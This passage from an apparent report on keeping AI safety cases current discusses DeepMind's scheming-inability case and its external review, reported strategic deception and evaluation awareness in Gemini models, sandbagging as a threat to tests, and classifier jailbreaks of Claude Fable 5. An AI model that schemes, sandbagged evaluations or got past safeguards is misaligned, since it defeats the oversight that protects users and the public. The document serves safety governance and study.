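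A comparative claim can easily rest on the assumption that the system is "safe anyway". If the last four models caused no known catastrophe, reviewers may treat the fifth as a routine update, even though it is the first that can work alone overnight. A developer writing a safety case for a model already on sale is tempted, as the Nimrod team was, to assume that it is safe, because the people who released it have already decided that it is.

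*Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, lists other faults in the military system: excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and documents that sat on a shelf. None of these depends on aircraft engineering, so AI companies could repeat all of them. For example, a policy team might write a safety case without input from the engineers who run the filters.

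*The Nimrod Review* recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues revived the term for AI in 2024. They suggested that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Their point about the history is fair, but it is a weak argument against the proposal, because someone assigned to argue that Nimrod XV230 could catch fire would have had a reason to look at the fuel and the hot pipe together.

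### Medical devices: approval before the change

American law treats some medical software as a device, and its maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that makers generally have to apply again each time they want to modify a device significantly. This is a burden for makers of AI software, which may need repeated adjustment. To reduce it, the FDA lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application, describing changes it hopes to make later. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

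FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025 and replaces a December 2024 version. Under this guidance, a plan should have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

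Take an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of a radiologist's list. Its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners that produce slightly different images. The plan might contain the following:

- Modification: retrain the program on images from new scanners. The type of patient, the condition and the radiologist's role stay the same.
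- Method: test the new version on 500 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 1,000 that don't, all from the new scanner and none from the training data. The 95% confidence intervals must lie above 90% for collapsed lungs detected and below 15% for false alarms. If the program passes, release it to five hospitals for a month and keep the old version ready.
- Impact assessment: false alarms could delay other urgent patients, which is why the plan limits them. Retraining could also make the program worse on old scanners, so testers repeat the test on images from those.

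Suppose the retrained program detects 465 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 93%. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 90.4%, just above the limit. The program raises a false alarm on 110 of the 1,000 other X-rays, or 11%, and the upper end of the confidence interval for that rate is about 13%. If the program also passes on the old scanners, the maker can release it to the five hospitals. If the testers had used only 100 X-rays with collapsed lungs and found the same 93%, the lower end would have been about 86% and the program would have failed, so the maker can't make the test easier by using fewer X-rays.

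Retraining for a new scanner is an update. Using the program on children, or letting it send patients home without a radiologist, would require a reframing. This plan covers neither change, so the maker would have to go through the FDA's ordinary process.

An AI developer could use such a plan for changes that are frequent and similar. For example, the coding agent's gateway allows 200 approved websites, and customers will keep asking for more. Reviewers could approve one procedure for adding documentation sites where strangers can't post. Before adding a site, staff would plant hostile instructions in a copy of it and count how often the agent obeyed them. They would also check whether the site let the agent send data out. Staff could then add sites every week without reopening the whole safety case. A similar plan could allow longer reasoning time, up to a limit testers had already examined.

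Such a plan is much less suitable for a new general-purpose model. After retraining, the X-ray program still does one task, so the developer only has to measure how well it does it. A new general-purpose model may have abilities that its developer doesn't yet know about, and the developer can't assess their impact in advance. The X-ray test also has right answers, and the program doesn't face an adversary. If the coding agent ignores 300 planted instructions out of 300, the rule of three suggests that it would obey fewer than 1% of instructions like those, but a determined attacker will look for one that is unlike them.

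Under the FDA's approach, reviewers agree on the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, which would help even with a new AI model. An AI company could ask outside reviewers to approve its tests and limits before training ends, when it can't yet know which limits would be convenient. If the model then showed an unexpected ability, the company would have to go back to the reviewers instead of writing its own new test.

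### The safety-science critique and the reply

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues judged frontier AI against these older practices. Developers and researchers justify AI safety cases partly by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. That justification works only if AI developers also adopt the methods that made safety cases useful there. Otherwise, the paper argues, developers are presenting evidence at the time of release and should describe it that way. It also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made, as the Nimrod's did.

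The critics say that safety engineers begin by listing the hazards. They remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record how much risk remains and who accepted it. AI researchers tend to start from a catastrophe and ask whether the model is capable of causing it. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. When a developer that records only catastrophic hazards revises its safety case, it won't have followed the smaller ones that grow with each release.

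They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The top goal in their own outline is that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. They break this goal down by two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Controls during development, deployment and use after release support the argument about each event.

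An AI developer could reply that it lacks the methods the critics want it to use. Nuclear engineers can calculate how a pipe will fail, but nobody can yet calculate how often a language model will deceive its users in untested situations. Feakins and colleagues concede much of this. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and they doubt that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, will work for large general-purpose neural networks. They also acknowledge that frontier AI, unlike carmaking and other industries, has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements.

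Their example shows how large the gap is. They suggest reducing the risk from the model's weapons knowledge by training it on human feedback and then adding deliberative alignment, which teaches it to reason about safety rules before answering. The company's risk owner may then accept the model flattering users somewhat more as a side effect. The example gives no figure for the weapons risk before or after any of these steps, so a reader can't tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

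ALARP doesn't fully solve the problem either. Feakins and colleagues point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, because a company may stop adding precautions once further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the company could never release anything. Someone still has to put a finite value on the harm or decide what probability is low enough.

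The reply is good where the critics want numbers, but much of what they recommend doesn't need any. A company can name the person who accepts each remaining risk, record why it chose a safeguard, and keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the action taken on each. The X-ray program also weakens the reply, because it is AI and its maker can still set limits and test against them. The main obstacle is the number of different things a general-purpose model can do, which a developer can reduce by restricting what it sells.

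A hazard log would also have helped with hazards that Kelly and McDermid's method can't trace, such as one customer's code reaching another through the coding agent's memory. The company could have logged that hazard when it wrote the original safety case, then closed the entry with the note "no memory between sessions". An engineer who searched the log for "memory" before the upgrade would have found the entry and reopened it.

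## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its external review

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. They wrote it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as part of a paper on tests of stealth and situational awareness. In April 2026 an outside team published a detailed review. The reviewers objected, among other things, that the case never defined the system it covered and had no mechanism for staying valid as the system changed.

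### The argument

This is an inability argument, so Phuong and colleagues don't try to prove that Gemini shares its developer's aims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two branches:

- Top claim: a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".
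- Branch 1: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
- Branch 2: the model lacks at least one of these. Evidence: its results on tests of each.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment, and stealth is its ability to evade oversight. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three threat models behind the first branch. A scheming model could cause harm through the software it writes (code sabotage), the research it helps with (research sabotage) or the advice it gives to people in charge (decision sabotage). The case covers internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff.

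The stealth threshold comes from a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. The inability argument therefore depends on a safeguard. If staff review the model's work less carefully, the safety case weakens even if the model hasn't changed.

In a stealth test, the model must reach a forbidden objective without arousing suspicion. In a situational awareness test, it must notice something about its own set-up and use it to complete a task. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges, and concluded that it still lacked the abilities needed for scheming. Google had run the tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and applied the results to the final version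 because general capability tests showed no material change.

Google also used the inability claim to interpret other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's experts judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. If the inability claim fails, Google will have to reassess that judgement too.

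### What the reviewers found

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the charity SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They used Assurance 2.0, a method of building and challenging safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

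The reviewers first read the case separately so that they wouldn't influence one another. The team then checked the logic, mapped possible routes to harm and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three "counter-cases", which, much like a risk case, argued that the safety case didn't justify deployment.

The reviewers couldn't tell which system the safety case covered. It might include only the model's weights, or also the tools, memory and software around them. "Internal deployment" might mean Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers wrote their own description of a deployed system, with eleven components, and concluded that the tests examined only one, the language model. Without such a description, an engineer can't decide whether the safety case still covers the system after a new tool is added.

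Phuong and colleagues also left "severe harm" undefined. The reviewers took it to mean a single incident that caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These incidents show that one approved change can cause enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice, and the Knight Capital example is weak because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. The safety case's top claim isn't limited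 to hidden sabotage, so the reviewers recommend either narrowing it or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm.

On the second branch, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show these abilities on the chosen tasks. They found weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use, partly because nobody had ruled out sandbagging. Sandbagging matters more than the "at least one" in the argument suggests, because it could invalidate both sets of tests at once. If reviewers were 90% sure that the model lacked each ability, and the two doubts were independent, the chance that it had both would be 1%. But if there were a 5% chance that sandbagging had invalidated both sets of tests, the chance that the model had both abilities could be close to 5%.

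The case was supposed to cover "immediate successors" of the model within four months. Barrett and colleagues call this boundary informal and object that it isn't tied to anything measurable. Counted from the paper's publication, the four months ended in September 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro came out. A three-month review would take up most of a four-month validity period.

### How an inability argument expires

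An AI developer works hard to give its models the abilities that this safety case says they lack, whereas no nuclear operator tries to crack its reactor's graphite. An agent is more useful if it understands its surroundings, and planning and creativity make a better assistant but also help with stealth. Barrett and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem with the case, since the developer's ordinary product work could undermine it before the next assessment.

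If the developer repeats the tests only at each release, it may not notice when the argument fails. Suppose a model solves three of the eleven awareness challenges in January. In March, engineers give it a memory and a prompt describing the company's computer systems. It could now solve seven, but nobody tests it again until the next release in May, so staff rely for two months on a safety case that no longer holds. Testing before public release may also be too late for a safety case about internal use, because staff can start using a model before the public does.

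This can happen without any change to the weights, as with the coding agent's internet access. An awareness test measures whether the model can work out facts about its situation, but a prompt, a retrieved document or notes from an earlier session can supply those facts. Barrett and colleagues argue that the surrounding software can also provide part of the stealth, so the model needs less of both abilities than the case assumes. Google ran the Gemini 3 Pro tests with scaffolding that helped the model plan and reflect. That makes the tests more realistic, but engineers may be using better scaffolding four months later.

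### Boundaries and triggers for this case

Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case should at least define its validity boundaries and its re-evaluation triggers, supported by monitoring of incidents and near misses. The boundaries should specify the model version, the deployment and the capability level. Possible triggers include a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment and new information about threats. The reviewers don't draft either for Gemini. The following draft is an illustration, with invented limits:

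| Element | Boundary: the case holds only while | Trigger: reassess as soon as |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights are the ones that testers used | A further training run finishes |
| Software | The model has only the prompts, tools and memory that testers gave it | A team asks for a new tool or a longer memory |
| Users | No more than 500 research staff use it, and it can't change live products | Another department asks for access |
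| Oversight | Staff catch at least 80% of the faults that colleagues plant in code for review | The share they catch falls below 90% |
| Capability | The model solves at most five of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges | It solves four awareness challenges, or its success rate on any stealth challenge rises by 10 percentage points |
| Time | The tests are less than four months old | The tests are three months old, or someone publishes a better way to draw out these abilities |

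After a trigger, the case still holds while the company reassesses it. Once the system crosses a boundary, the company must bring it back within the boundary or stop using it until there is a new case. Triggers therefore have to occur before the system reaches a boundary, early enough to leave time to revise the case.

Suppose a team asks for a longer memory in the sixth week. The request is a trigger, so testers repeat all the challenges with the longer memory switched on. If the model solves five awareness challenges and still only one stealth challenge, it remains within the capability boundary, and reviewers can decide whether to extend the software boundary to include the longer memory. If it solves seven awareness challenges, the team has to work without the longer memory until the company has a new argument.

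The stealth trigger uses the success rate on each challenge because there are only four challenges, and solving a second would raise the score from 25% to 50%. Success rates are also noisy. Suppose the model's true success rate on each stealth challenge is 20% and testers make 50 attempts at each. If they repeat the tests on the unchanged model, the chance that at least one rate will appear to rise by 10 points or more is over one in three. With 200 attempts per challenge, the chance is below 3%. A false alarm takes only some staff time, so a company might accept a few, but staff who see one every month may start to ignore the alarms.

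### When Google re-evaluates its models

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains Google's company-wide rules. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was the latest on Google DeepMind's list of versions in late July. Google published that version ten days before the date on the external review, so it isn't a reply to the review.

The framework uses two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level (TCL), new in version 3.1, covers significant risks that may appear at lower capability levels. Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

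A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it meets two conditions. It must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google's November 2025 report gave only the first condition. The second sensibly requires Google to consider its argument as well as benchmark scores, but it also lets Google decide that the argument still holds before running the full tests that might show otherwise. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, complains more broadly that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

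Google applies these conditions by comparing versions of a model after further training. This could miss the longer memory in the example above, since adding it requires no training. Google also tries to test models with the kinds of tools and scaffolding that people are likely to build around them. It monitors models after release and says it "may" update a safety case as a result, but it doesn't commit to reassessing the case after a specified change in tools or internal access.

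Google's alert thresholds are closer to what the reviewers want. Google sets them to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level (CCL) before the next assessment, and may test more often if rapid progress makes the safety buffer too small. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the threshold. Changing it is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a developer under commercial pressure could also do so to postpone a difficult revision.

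The relevant threshold for scheming is the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Once a model reaches it, Google promises to periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. This partly answers the objection about testing only at release, although Google doesn't say how often it will make these assessments. The framework requires a safety case only for a model that reaches a CCL, so a model could reach the stealth threshold without Google having to write a safety case.

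### Google's reply and Gemini 4

Google could reply that the reviewers judged a piece of research as if it were meant to justify deployment. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google calls this approach to misalignment "nascent" and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Phuong and colleagues had also identified many of the defeaters, including the possibility that poor testing had led them to underestimate the model, and expected the case to hold only in the near future. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether Google had used the case to decide on deployment, and that the gaps in the case reflect the state of the field.

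This defends the original paper well, but it is a weaker defence of how Google later used the argument. When Google's experts discounted the evidence of deception in Gemini 3 Pro, they relied on the inability claim to reach a conclusion about a model that Google was releasing.

By October 2026 Google no longer relied on inability alone. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google released its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the model's safety documents, quotes Google as saying it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the stealth threshold. It also reports that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise when it is being tested, which makes low scores less convincing.

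An inability argument needs a clear margin below the threshold, and a model "approaching" the threshold may not have one, even if it hasn't reached it. Google now also relies on a system that monitors agents' actions and written reasoning, and on a team that responds to alerts. This reframes the safety case, because its system boundary now includes the monitors and the people who act on them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an overall assessment of loss-of-control risks with a section on its key assumptions, which would be a natural place to set validity boundaries.

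Google launched its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, four weeks after Argon's restricted release (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). Google's framework calls for a full assessment before release if Carbon counts as a new frontier model. If Carbon counts as a later version of Argon, Google has to repeat that assessment only if both conditions are met.

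## A safeguard beaten after release: the misuse safety case and Claude Fable 5

Outsiders start testing a safeguards argument on the day a model is released. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could keep the argument up to date. The developer measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, uses that time to estimate the expected harm, and repeats this for as long as the model is on sale.

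In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, because researchers had got past its safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered and had no shared standard for deciding.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice here is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests. It also uses classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), checks customers' identities and bans suspicious accounts. In simplified form, the argument runs:

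- Top claim: the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold T to the expected harm.
- Claim: the only way it could add that much is by helping novices along one particular route. Evidence: experts' assessment of capability tests.
- Claim: the developer's estimate of the risk, now and a month ahead, is no lower than the true risk. Evidence: red-team results and a risk model.
- Claim: the developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards T. Evidence: its written policies.
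- Claim: the safeguards will stay in place.

The developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards. The testers work through harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent the route to harm, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. The developer doesn't ban testers, because they would waste time opening new accounts. Instead, a second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total whenever the tester would have been banned.

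The risk model then needs several estimates from experts: the number of attempts to cause harm each year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long people persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with time. Expected yearly harm is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how long attempts last, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attempts.

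Safeguards reduce the risk by costing attackers time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would need one month to reach a certain point, and getting past the safeguards takes another three. The novice now needs four months to have the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts R with no assistant at all. The difference is the assistant's "uplift", which the developer compares with T. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently a misprint.)

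### How one new jailbreak changes the result

The numbers in this example are invented. Experts expect 100 attempts a year, of which 90 last four months and 10 last twelve. Each success would cause $1 billion of damage, and the developer sets T at $250 million a year. Without AI, the short attempts never succeed and the long ones succeed 0.5% of the time, which gives 0.05 successes a year. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 0.1% after one month, 0.4% after two, 1% after three, 2% after four, 4% after six and 10% after twelve.

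Before release, the red team finds that the safeguards make misuse attempts take four times as long. A four-month attempt therefore gets only as far as one month with an unprotected assistant, and a twelve-month attempt only as far as three. The expected number of successes is 90 × 0.1% + 10 × 1%, or 0.19 a year, which is 0.14 more than without AI. The assistant therefore adds $140 million of expected damage a year, which is low enough for the developer to release it.

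Two months later a tester finds a jailbreak that cuts the delay, so that everything takes only twice as long. The developer reruns the calculation:

| Situation | Time needed for one month's progress | Expected successes a year | Increase due to the assistant | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 4 months | 0.19 | 0.14 | $140 million |
| After the new jailbreak | 2 months | 0.76 | 0.71 | $710 million |
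| After a universal jailbreak | 1 month | 2.80 | 2.75 | $2.75 billion |

A universal jailbreak makes the assistant answer every question as if it had no safeguards, which removes the delay. The new jailbreak raises the estimate well above T, so the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

The risk takes time to reach these levels after a jailbreak appears, because novices need months to make use of it. Clymer and colleagues simulate this delay using example settings. In their simulation, the risk starts to climb when a universal jailbreak appears and passes T three months later. They allow the developer one month to respond, a figure they call arbitrary, so a developer that notices the jailbreak within two months can still act in time. After that, the forecast for a month ahead is already above T.

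The developer therefore has to keep looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue throughout the deployment, with testers free to search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as attackers would. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests another source of warnings, a jailbreak bounty that pays outsiders to report what they find.

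A safety case of this kind is also useful in an emergency. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe an incident team responding to a jailbreak that someone has posted on social media. The team reads the safety case made at release to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. With a risk model, the team could also measure how much time the jailbreak saves and recalculate the risk the same day.

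### Where the estimate could be wrong

Nobody knows how many people will try to cause a catastrophe with an AI assistant. If the example assumed 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the estimated added damage at release would be $280 million, already above T. If experts could say only that the number lay between 30 and 300, the estimate would range from $42 million to $420 million, and the developer couldn't tell whether the release was acceptable. The comparison over time is more reliable because the jailbreak multiplies the added damage by about five whatever the number of attempts. The risk model therefore gives better evidence that the risk has grown than that it was low to begin with.

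Errors about persistence don't cancel out in the same way. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. A widely shared jailbreak might attract people who had thought the task too hard, which could shorten the three months.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but reply that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that very cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. In the example, the cautious choice of 300 attempts would block the release. Their reply is reasonable if the developer shows the decision-makers the whole range, but a single figure just below T would give them false confidence.

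Red-teamers also differ from real attackers. Employees with shares in the company may not want to delay a launch, contractors get bored, and neither can legally use a stolen identity to open an account. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring skilled contractors without shares, paying them bonuses for success, and replacing those who do much worse than the rest. They also suggest holding an open competition that pays only for results, and asking experts to account for the illegal methods that red-teamers can't use.

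These measures should produce testers who are better than the average novice, which is what the safety case requires. But the average novice's skill matters less once an expert has published a jailbreak that every novice can use. To address this, Clymer and colleagues have testers search for published jailbreaks. A group that shares a jailbreak privately could still go unnoticed for more than two months.

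The approach depends on harm taking time. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to do serious damage, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. Some cyberattacks may fall into this category, because an experienced attacker could need only one answer that reveals a flaw in widely used software.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so its safety depended on its safeguards. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers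 to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that was much larger than for any earlier model.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. Their report described Fable identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the report and, on 12 June, applied export controls to both models. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement from that evening. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

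CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A script that Willison, a programmer, used to message Fable every minute stopped getting answers at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

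### What changed before the return

Anthropic kept the same model and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

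This was an update, because the hazard and the general argument stayed the same. The repair took at most 18 days, within the one month that Clymer and colleagues allow, but the model was offline throughout.

A 99% block rate is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though other safeguards might catch someone who tries that often. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and attackers will try variations.

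The other evidence came mostly from Anthropic. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic doesn't explain how it ran these comparisons. If the testers told the weaker models where to look, the flaws would have been much easier to find.

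Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement doesn't explain what had convinced them or whether they now accepted Anthropic's view of the jailbreak.

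Four weeks later, the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced the results of independent tests in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The search cost more than $14,200 for each of the latter two models, whereas finding one universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 cost about $58.

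This is good evidence that Fable resists known methods of attack. FAR.AI drew its attacks from publicly documented techniques and describes its standard as a minimum. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that passed. FAR.AI's count also leaves out narrow jailbreaks, and the jailbreak Anthropic and the government were arguing about was narrow.

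### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets answers to requests that the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classes all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by 30 June as minor. In its view, Amazon's technique involved only routine defensive work, revealed nothing that depended on the model's special abilities, and gave attackers no more help than other public models would.

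The trade publication Techzine broadly agrees. Its *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the jailbreak minor at most and the government's response outsized, but admits knowing little about the details.

The government cited national security. According to Bove, it feared that hostile actors could use jailbreaks to get past the models' protections against malicious use. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

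Officials had some reason to worry even if everything in Amazon's report was harmless. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the public from misusing its exceptional hacking skills, and outsiders had got past them within three days. The researchers' technique might also have been able to produce more than the report showed. Anthropic needed time to test that, and restricting access in the meantime was a cautious choice. The case for restricting only foreign nationals is weaker, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

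Anthropic also gave its critics an argument when it published a detailed list of what Fable's classifiers should block. The list classes exploit development as high-risk, and Amazon's researchers had obtained an exploit demonstration, so by Anthropic's own standard the classifiers had let through something they were meant to stop. Anthropic can still call the jailbreak minor because even its smallest current model could produce the same code, but that defence depends on the comparison with other models.

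The comparison is fair for Kimi K2.7, which Techzine describes as open source, so nobody can recall it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic could restrict that model too. Clymer and colleagues measure added risk against a world with no assistant at all, whereas Anthropic measures it against everything already available. If every developer did the same, each could point to the others' models, and the accepted risk would rise with every release, a version of bio-creep in which the whole industry's models set the baseline.

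### When a finding defeats the argument

A jailbreak defeats a safeguards argument only if it contradicts one of the argument's claims. Anthropic had said at launch that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so Amazon's report that Fable's classifiers could be bypassed was not enough to refute its argument. Anthropic's claim was closer to saying that Fable gives attackers no dangerous help that they couldn't get elsewhere, and a jailbreak would have to provide such help to defeat it.

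The risk model leads to a similar conclusion for narrow jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 50 equally well-protected requests, and getting past the safeguards adds three months to a task that would otherwise take one. A jailbreak that unlocks one of the 50 saves about two days, which barely changes the expected harm. But this assumes the attacker needs all 50 answers. If the unlocked request reveals an unknown flaw in a power company's software, the attacker may not need the other 49. AI Frontiers argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous, and cites the Fable shutdown. The shutdown shows that officials were alarmed, but not that the jailbreak could have caused harm.

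A harmless jailbreak can damage a safety case by casting doubt on the tests behind it. Suppose a red team spends 2,000 hours on a model without getting past a classifier, and the developer predicts in its safety case that outsiders will need months. If someone succeeds on the third day, the prediction was wrong, even if they only got help with an ordinary bug. The developer should recalculate the risk using the shorter time and ask why its testers missed the method. Anthropic had expected outsiders to find many minor jailbreaks, but its account of the episode contains no forecast of how soon. Readers therefore can't tell whether a jailbreak after three days should have lowered Anthropic's confidence in its testing.

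An incident team therefore has to judge both what a jailbreak lets attackers do and what it reveals about the tests. The debate in June was almost entirely about what attackers could do. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's jailbreak probably didn't defeat the claim that Fable was safe enough to sell. Either way, it was a good reason to re-examine the evidence for that claim.

### A shared scale of severity

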